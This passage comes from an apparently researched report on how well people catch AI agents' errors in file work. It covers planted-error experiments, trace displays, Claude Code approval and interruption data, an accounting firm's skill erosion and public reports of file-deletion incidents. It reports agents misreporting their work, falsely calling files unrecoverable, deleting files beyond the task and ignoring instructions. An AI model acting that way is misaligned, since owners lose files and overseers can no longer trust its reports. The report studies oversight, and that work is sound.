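Only the first row shows people simply not checking. In the second row, people reran the example from the brief or asked the agent to check its own code, but these checks usually couldn't expose the error. For example, one program added up members' bills but ignored refunds. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, but they first had to think that refunds might go wrong. Similarly, the translator could open a dozen folders, find sensible names in all of them and never ask which price list is current.

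The brief listed every requirement and these participants could reopen it at any time, so many of them could have worked out what to test with more effort. Lack of knowledge may therefore not be the whole explanation. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which may mean that they were reading and thinking. It is hard to separate lack of effort from lack of knowledge here, because someone with no idea what might be wrong also has little reason to keep looking.

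Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent errors each, so this compares about two errors out of 12 with eight out of 14. Experience with AI agents showed no relationship with success, but a sample of 36 people would reveal only a fairly strong one, so experience may still help a little. Knowing the subject does seem to help people check agents, while the experiment gives no sign that they learn to do it simply by using them. File owners who delegate more may learn less about their own files, which are the subject they need to know.

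### Confidence after a missed error

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which the silent error remained, and they were hardly more confident when they had fixed it. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for programs they had fixed and 4.12 for those they hadn't. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. These figures show that an owner's confidence in her folder would be a poor guide to whether it contains errors, but they can't show exactly how overconfident people were, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability.

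Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they fixed the silent error and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the task where they fixed it. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others. So the translator may be able to tell that she checked this month's filing less carefully than last month's, even if she can't tell whether this month's is right.

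Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the error in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence stayed about the same, at 4.17 before the feedback and 4.09 after.

A larger experiment found a similar mismatch. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements about how code should behave. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident both times. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall. An agent that gives a reason for each new folder may therefore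 not make its mistakes easier to spot.

### One failure, then one success

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the visible failure had come immediately before, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to make them relax again. In an earlier interview, one person described a similar experience, saying that an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The idea also fits the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing. If so, an owner whose agent files correctly for months at a time would probably check its work less carefully.

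But the evidence for it is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people and the 24 from twelve, and one more repaired program would have doubled the 9%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for that.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before that round's visible failure. If a failure made people alert for a while and the alertness then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. A success that follows a failure may be especially reassuring, but it is at least as likely that the low figure is due to chance, given so few people. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the result suggestive.

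### Three items in the log, two in the cart

The programmers could run the agent's code to see what it did, but someone who delegates office work usually has to rely on the agent's summary, the action trace and the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and four claims about them. A report has to leave things out, so an owner who wants to know what happened to a particular file will often need the trace.

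*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find an agent's errors using a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

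In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect what person and agent achieved together:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

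The one wrong pizza order is a useful case because it was easy to check. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Noticing the missing item didn't require a good memory, since the participant had chosen the items minutes earlier and could have looked in the cart. The participant checked the agent's account of the work instead of the work itself. The translator would do the same if she read that the agent had moved 40 invoices and didn't open the folder.

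The other two tasks were harder to check from a trace. When the agent made an incomplete list of recipes, it had usually failed to scroll down to a section of examples. A trace shows only what the agent did, so a reader has to work out what else it should have done. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked at it only if something in the final answer seemed wrong, which can't catch an error in an answer that looks right.

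### Faster and more confident

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarised the agent's trace in three ways and asked participants whether its finished answers were right. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

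Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still misread a page. Likewise, an agent with a reasonable plan to sort files by subject and year can still put a father's tax form among his daughter's.

The third study combined the checklist with the full trace, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

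| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after catching one (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after missing one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either design. Accuracy was slightly higher with the redesigned trace only because people using the ordinary one also rejected two correct answers. The redesign made participants more confident when they missed an error. With it, they were also more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

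With 11 missed errors per design, the true effect on confidence could be anything from almost zero to very large, and the time saving is also uncertain. The checklist is a plausible reason for the rise in confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to it. The new design made the agent's account easier to read but added no evidence about whether it was true. In the pizza case, a checklist made this way would have had a tick beside all three items.

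Zhang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, got a similar result with a display that opens the web pages an agent relied on, as they were when the agent used them, and highlights the relevant details. Their 14 participants each used this display and an ordinary one that showed the agent's answer, links to its sources and a list of its steps. With the new display, participants found the work easier and reached a correct answer in 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 with the ordinary one. They ended up with the correct answer in 46 of 56 cases with the new display and 42 of 56 with the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance.

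One study did find that a new display helped people catch errors, and its tasks were closer to file management. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents checked finished jobs such as screening three CVs and entering the results in a spreadsheet, or adding customer reviews to a sheet unless they were already there. Each job contained an error from either the instructions or the agent. Participants found more errors when they had a diagram of the agent's steps, which let them open any step to see what information went in and what came out.

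The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why the diagram helped when flowcharts did poorly. Without the diagram, Wu and colleagues' participants had the instructions, a list of completed stages and the result, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants always had the full trace. Wu and colleagues' diagram also let people inspect the data at each step. Those who found the error had mostly compared several sources of evidence, which the participant with the pizza order didn't do. If the diagram worked because it allowed such comparisons, a display helps people find errors when it gives them something to compare with the agent's account, and making the account clearer helps much less on its own.

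### Stepping in while the agent works

An owner can also supervise the agent before it finishes the work, for example by agreeing on a plan first. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate live websites, in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

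The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy included a plan, but having a plan didn't improve people's ability to stop a visible problematic action to the same degree. For the translator, agreeing on a plan for her folder would mainly reduce the number of errors and would change her detection rate less. She would still benefit, because she would have fewer errors to catch.

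This also qualifies the encouraging result of the planted-error experiment, in which taking part in the work helped people find errors later. Reading and approving a plan involves people much less than getting a program to work, and may not teach them enough to recognise a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues in which involving people in planning also failed to give them an appropriate level of trust in the agent.

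According to Chen and colleagues, it also mattered whether people who had the controls to intervene could tell when a risky moment called for their judgement. A request to delete a folder is easy to recognise as risky, but moving a glossary to "Reference" looks harmless unless the person remembers that another program opens the file.

### Other people's tasks, in a single session

All the participants in these experiments had an agent. The researchers compared displays, strategies and types of error, but not people who delegate with people who do the work themselves. The results therefore show that people check agents poorly, but not that delegation made them worse at it. The researchers also didn't follow participants for months. The only change over time that Dissanayake and colleagues measured was an improvement after participants had seen their own results, whereas owners rarely get a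 list of the errors they missed last time.

Participants also checked somebody else's data, a stranger's aquarium trip or a set of sample CVs, against written instructions, so they had no mental model of their own data that could help them or fade. Using personal data would also be difficult, because people don't always have a fixed idea of what counts as correct. One participant in the first trace study noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". That participant and two others noticed that aquarium prices varied from day to day, and the three wanted to calculate the saving in different ways. Researchers using people's own folders would have to ask each owner beforehand which files matter and where they belong, and those questions might refresh the owner's memory.

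Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a real folder. Two thirds of the programs in the silent-error experiment were faulty, as were half of the answers in the third trace study and all the jobs that Wu and colleagues chose. Participants could therefore work out that they should be suspicious, and one programmer, after seeing the first round's results, thought there might be a trap in the tasks and checked more carefully. People who expect their agent to be right will probably check less than these participants did.

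However, participants had little to lose. Another programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that he would check more if the stakes were high. The translator might well check her father's tax form more carefully than a stranger's museum tickets, if she notices that the form was among the hundreds of files the agent moved.

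## Usage records, surveys and workplace studies

The experiments on checking agents' work lasted a single session, so they can't show how people's checking changes over months of real use. Companies that sell agents can measure part of this, because their software logs when a user approves, refuses or interrupts an action. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, but they rarely show whether the agent had made a mistake. They are therefore better evidence of how closely people supervise agents than of how many errors people find.

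### Approving and interrupting

Most of the published data concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience by their use of full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, and by how often they interrupt a turn. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

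| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

In the first row, new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the second row, new users had completed about ten.

People may stop approving individual actions because they have become complacent or, as Anthropic suggests, because they have changed how they supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The translator might likewise stop approving every file move but watch closely when the agent reaches her contracts.

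The rise in interruptions only weakly supports this explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share is the same for new and experienced users, new users stepped in to correct or inform the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in 2.9%. People who approve each action can also stop the agent by refusing, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

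The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked working this way had probably left before reaching that many. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

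Still, intervening less can be reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged each task's success from the session record, and it could easily have counted a task with a silent error as a success.

People also seem to supervise complicated jobs less than simple ones. In agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical in jobs with many steps, such as reorganising 2,000 files.

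### Prompts, plans and expertise

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But the approval rate can't establish that, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

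To test whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

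This is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. Every tester had to respond to the command on the screen, so most either didn't read it or didn't recognise the danger. The decline during a session suggests attention was at least part of the problem, although long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

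Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of them may only have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught mistakes. But users can judge a plan against their own goals, which they know well, while approving an action often means judging a command they may not understand.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. This division suits filing less well than programming, where a user can often test the result without caring how the agent wrote the code. A plan with eleven subfolders doesn't specify whether a particular tax form belongs to the translator or her father, so the agent decides while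 carrying out the plan.

The same analysis rated how well each user knew the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices also gave up more often.

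In this analysis, people who knew their subject delegated more per instruction and recovered better when something went wrong. This result is partly circular, because Claude's ratings of people's expertise took into account what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. The analysis also can't show whether experts keep their knowledge after years of delegating.

New users may now skip the stage of approving each action, which earlier users took hundreds of sessions to move past. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Future approval records will therefore be less useful for measuring how carefully people check.

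### Failures that people remember

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked users which failures they had encountered and how easy these were to notice. To make a list of possible failures, they first collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts describing an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't want. They sorted these failures into 23 types, such as working outside the task, running on without making progress, or reporting actions the agent never took. In one case, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later discovered it had missed one.

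People can only post about failures they have noticed, so this collection leaves out all undetected errors. Most of the posts are about programming. Mittal and colleagues used the collection to identify what kinds of failure occur, not to measure how often they occur.

They then surveyed 73 people who often delegated tasks to agents. When asked to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, only 36 described a specific failure of this kind. Their answers covered just 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the types and said whether they had experienced each one. With these prompts, at least one person reported experiencing each type. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

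If people decide how closely to check an agent's work by recalling past failures, they may be relying on a small and unrepresentative sample. But someone who can't recall a past failure in a survey might still remember it when a similar situation comes up. Forgetting that an agent flattered you is also less harmful than forgetting that it overwrote a file.

Participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. The correlation between the two ratings across the 23 types of failure was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

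The earlier calculation, in which the translator ended up slightly worse off with a better agent, assumed that she caught severe errors as often as trivial ones. If severe errors are harder to notice, she would lose more time with either agent than calculated.

However, people rated written scenarios, and nobody measured how many would notice an actual failure. The two ratings may also influence each other, since people could consider a failure serious because they would miss it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

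People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned what to look for, or the difference could arise solely because people who had missed a failure would have answered that they had never experienced one, so the experienced group included only those who had noticed. In the silent-error experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which did measure detection, experience with agents showed no relationship with success.

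Participants most often said they had responded to a failure, or would respond to one, by giving the agent different instructions. Those who had only imagined a failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to favour new instructions and more checking by hand. One participant now always looks through the list of changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

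### Confidence and spot checks

The best-known survey of AI use at work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), collected 936 examples from 319 knowledge workers. Most were ordinary uses of AI tools, such as drafting an email, rather than delegation to agents. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Participants also described spending less effort on producing the work and more on checking it and fitting it to their needs.

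Respondents' reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that it wasn't their job, and too little knowledge of the subject to improve the AI's answer. The first two are reasons for checking less, but the third is closer to lacking the knowledge needed to check. Delegation could make the third reason more common if it erodes people's knowledge of their files. The survey can't establish that, because it questioned people only once and relied on self-reports. It also measured confidence, which in the silent-error experiment was a poor guide to whether an error remained.

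When people do check, they often check only a sample. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. They also cite a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

Spot checks work badly when errors are rare. Of the translator's seven errors, five affect files that are still in her folder. If each affects one file and she opens 50 of the 1,960 files at random, she has only about a 12% chance of opening any of the five. She can do much better by going straight to the files that matter, such as her current price list and her lease, but she has to know which files those are, so even choosing what to check depends on her mental model.

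She might also use the agent's summary to decide where to look. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that summaries mentioned about the same share of the agent's actions whether or not the session later needed a human correction, so a short summary isn't a warning sign. They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A less accurate summary could therefore seem more familiar to an owner who remembers approving the plan.

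People whose job is to evaluate agents check much more thoroughly. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or updating a file of results. The team runs each task under fixed conditions, then examines the output, trace and logs instead of watching the agent work. Closer review showed that some apparently successful tasks had relied on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

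The biologists and computer scientists in this team had written the tasks themselves and could run them again, so they knew what acceptable work looked like. People who delegate work on their own files do so to save time, and they can rarely repeat the job under controlled conditions. Laboratory staff who needed a close review to find such faults would presumably have missed many of them if they had only glanced at the output.

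Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. This weakens the reassuring explanation of the Claude Code data, because moving from approving each step to intervening when necessary is sensible only if users can tell when to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 695 reported incidents. What people could see, stop or undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the underlying model. In some incidents, people had stopped supervising while the system was still working as expected.

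### An accounting firm without its software

Usage records and surveys provide little evidence about what people still know after years of delegation. The closest workplace parallel is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a case study of an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which the researchers call AccComp. The firm's staff handed most of a complicated procedure over to software while remaining responsible for the results, much as people do when they delegate a workflow to an AI agent, although this software was not an AI agent.

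The procedure was fixed asset accounting. Companies spread the cost of buildings, machines and vehicles over several years, and the amount they write off in a year can differ between their accounts and their tax return. If accountants don't keep track of these differences, the two sets of figures diverge, and after a few years it is hard to find out why. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

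Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method, and the program calculated the rest. It also produced reports that looked just like the tax office's form, and answers to questions the tax office might ask. The maker updated the program whenever the law changed.

The program worked extremely well. The tax office had often asked questions about unclear or incorrect reports, and these questions almost stopped. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," one experienced accountant said.

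Over the next seven years, the accountants stopped following how the program reached its results. It had a function that explained its calculations, but they rarely used it. They also stopped keeping up with the rules, and one recalled tuning out during internal training because the program already handled the details. Finally, they stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer.

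Nobody noticed the loss because the reports were correct. Staff also had more time for other work, so managers had no obvious reason to insist on training. They had appointed one accountant to stay up to date and teach the others. The firm encouraged the rest to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and nobody tested what they knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the program's explanations may have encouraged people to rely on it, because they could always look something up. An agent's action trace could reassure people in the same way, even if they never read it.

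In 2015, AccComp replaced several programs with one to simplify its computer systems. The new program had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers who chose it didn't realise how much work the old software had been doing. The accountant responsible for training the others disagreed with the decision and soon left. The remaining accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. The old program had done this automatically, and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. When the head of the department asked where certain figures in a tax report came from, she was told they came from the old program's report. Consultants from that program's maker had to trace the missing amounts and correct the reports. According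 to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced penalties.

To relearn the procedure, the accountants studied old client records, tax law and the program's manual, and tried to reconstruct its calculations in spreadsheets. The firm made training compulsory and had them write down what they learned. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a vicious circle. Relying on the program made the work easier, so people paid less attention to the work and their skills faded. Working without the program then became harder, which gave them more reason to rely on it. Researchers who write about cognitive debt suspect that programmers' understanding declines in a similar way. The case suggests that such a circle can occur at work, but it can't confirm the explanation, because Rinta-Kahila's team developed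 their model from the same interviews.

The evidence consists mainly of 25 interviews with 16 people, which began in November 2016, after the firm had dropped the program. In the first round, the researchers asked how automation affected people's skills, and were surprised to hear that three experienced accountants were already struggling without the program. In the next round, they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless an interviewee used it first. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the program arrived, so the evidence of a decline rests on what people remembered. Two of those affected had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points, so what looked like forgetting was partly a failure to learn. The better evidence of real loss comes from a colleague with long experience of fixed assets, who also felt unsure how to do the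 work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same firm, so the two publications amount to one case.

The accountants' main problem also differed from failing to catch an agent's mistakes, because it began only after the program was gone. As far as anyone knew, the program had made no mistakes. But the accountants had stopped examining its reports and no longer knew how it produced them, so they would probably have missed many errors if it had made any. When they took over the work, they overlooked a missing step for months.

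The parallel is closest for routine workflows. If an agent prepares the translator's invoices every month, she could forget which clients pay a different rate or why one needs a separate form, just as the accountants lost track of the steps in their procedure. The parallel is weaker for a folder of personal files, where she mainly needs to know about particular documents. The accountants relearned their procedure from a manual, but she couldn't relearn what she had forgotten about her files that way.

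AccComp also had outsiders checking its figures. The tax office and clients noticed the mismatches that its accountants had missed. Hardly anyone checks a private person's folders, so the translator might not learn that her agent had filed the wrong price list as current until she had sent it to a client.

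## Recorded file errors by agents and who noticed them

AccComp's accountants learned of their errors from outsiders. Owners of ordinary folders have to find out some other way, and public reports of damaged files show how. Unlike the errors planted in experiments, the errors in these reports affected real files that mattered to somebody. But nearly all the reports come from people who noticed something, so they are better evidence of how errors are discovered than of how many are.

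### 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were posts on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The researchers analysed the consequences in 207 reports, of which 158 described confirmed harm and 49 described attacks shown to be possible. The other 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

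| Question | Answer, where known | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| | Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| | Gave a false account | 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately | 83% |
| | Later | 10% |
| | Not at all | 8% |
| Could the user undo the harm? | Yes, easily | 31% |
| | Yes, with substantial effort | 29% |
| | Only in part | 17% |
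| | No | 23% |

The 83% covers only errors that people reported, so the detection rate among all errors could be very low. In an invented example, agents make 1,000 errors in people's files. The owners notice 200 at once, another 200 months later, and the other 600 never. One in ten of the owners who notice at once writes about it online, but only one in 50 of those who notice late does, because by then they may not connect the loss with the agent. That makes 20 posts about errors noticed at once and four about errors noticed late. The owner noticed immediately in 83% of the posts, but owners noticed only 20% of all the errors that quickly.

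The 8% also doesn't measure the share of errors that people miss. An error that the user never notices is reported only if somebody else finds it. These reports came from security researchers and mostly concerned passwords or keys that an agent had leaked without the user's knowledge. Nobody reports a lease with the wrong name on the user's behalf. Zhong and colleagues sorted the damage into overwriting (44%), deletion (39%) and leaks (17%), and a document in the wrong folder doesn't fit well into any of these groups.

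Since agents recognised the harm in only about a fifth of cases, most users who noticed immediately probably found out some other way. An empty drive is hard to overlook, but other losses can look like an improvement. Zhong and colleagues point out that programmers may not notice that an agent has deleted code if the error messages disappear with it. Similarly, somebody who asked for a tidier folder could be pleased with a deletion.

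A few of the reports are about filing. In one, Claude Cowork destroyed 110 legal documents stored in Apple's iCloud, which can keep a document online and leave only a placeholder on the computer. The agent copied the empty placeholders and then deleted the originals. Counting the files would probably not have revealed the loss, since there would have been one copy for every original. But anyone who opened a copy would have seen that it was empty, even if they didn't remember what the document had said.

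In another case, an agent reorganising a folder deleted years of teaching resources because it couldn't categorise them, when it should have archived them. An owner's knowledge would matter more here, because often only the owner understands the purpose of files that fit no category. A third agent changed a script so that it deleted 50 voice recordings, along with the results of seven sessions the user had spent choosing which ones to keep.

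One agent deleted the specification it was working from and then falsely claimed to know nothing about it. Another deleted a user's unsaved work, restored some old files as if they were the missing ones, and then deleted everything again. A user who remembered the file names but not which version was current might accept such a recovery as real.

Knowing the data before the work starts offers limited protection, because the agent may not follow instructions based on that knowledge. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent didn't follow the user's explicit instructions. In 28 of those, the model could no longer see the instruction because the harness had condensed a long session to make room. If the translator tells her agent at the start to leave the glossary where it is, she may still have to check afterwards that it did.

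Zhong and colleagues considered the user's review a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the agent acted without asking the user because automatic approval was on. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Another user repeatedly approved the deletion of settings files without reading the prompts. In these cases, people could have lost files even if they knew them well.

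The researchers used the reports to argue for a filesystem they have built, so they were looking for harm, not jobs that went well. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

### A syllabus and a software project

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a message from Claude admitting it had deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus, along with notes from a 2023 class. Claude also wrote that the files could not be restored, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), but Dropbox still had them, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* explains. Both outlets rely on Baude's account.

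The agent reported this error itself, so Baude didn't need to remember what had been in the folder. But in the same message, it wrongly said the files couldn't be recovered. Somebody had to know that Dropbox held copies, or think to check. An owner who knew little about where her files were stored might have believed the message and given up.

If Claude had reported only that it had checked the page numbers, Baude would presumably have noticed that the current syllabus was missing only when he next needed it, since his request concerned old notes and gave him little reason to check it. He might not have noticed that the 2023 notes were missing until he next taught from them. Services such as Dropbox keep deleted files for a limited time, so the notes could have been permanently lost by then. Whether he noticed in time would have depended on how well he knew his own files.

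A message from the agent also revealed the deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data and completed most of its tasks. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes what went wrong with one of the remaining tasks. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

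The copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Its log listed 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of these to the old copy and the other 48,218 to the live project. The agent then told him to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished its 103-second run.

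Nobody could have stopped the deletion by watching. If the developer had examined the script before it ran and remembered that the copy was full of links to the live project, he might have seen the danger in deleting it, much as the translator might remember that another program opens her glossary. The deletion also damaged the project's local version history, and he had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

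The only source for this account is the developer, who described the loss in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost.

Stories like these probably reach the news partly because the agent admitted the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another example from August 2026, in which the agent replied "Sorry, typo". These stories show that accidents have continued since Zhong and colleagues stopped collecting reports. But most agents in that collection did not promptly admit their mistakes, so readers of the news could easily expect more warning than they would get.

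### A deletion that passed every check

A quieter case is more relevant to auditing. In *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a blogger describes asking an agent to clean up a folder of personal notes. The agent gathered the bookmarks into one table and deleted 474 files. It reported what the files had contained, why their content belonged in the table and which few files it had chosen to keep.

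The blogger found the report convincing but checked it anyway. The version history showed the right number of deletions, and four of the files that the agent said it had kept were still there. The blogger also compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes, and they matched. The blogger concluded that the deletions were correct.

Later that night, a separately written program found 196 web addresses missing from the table. The original conversion had copied only the first address in each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The old files were still in the version history, so the blogger could recover the missing addresses, and the table grew to 919 rows.

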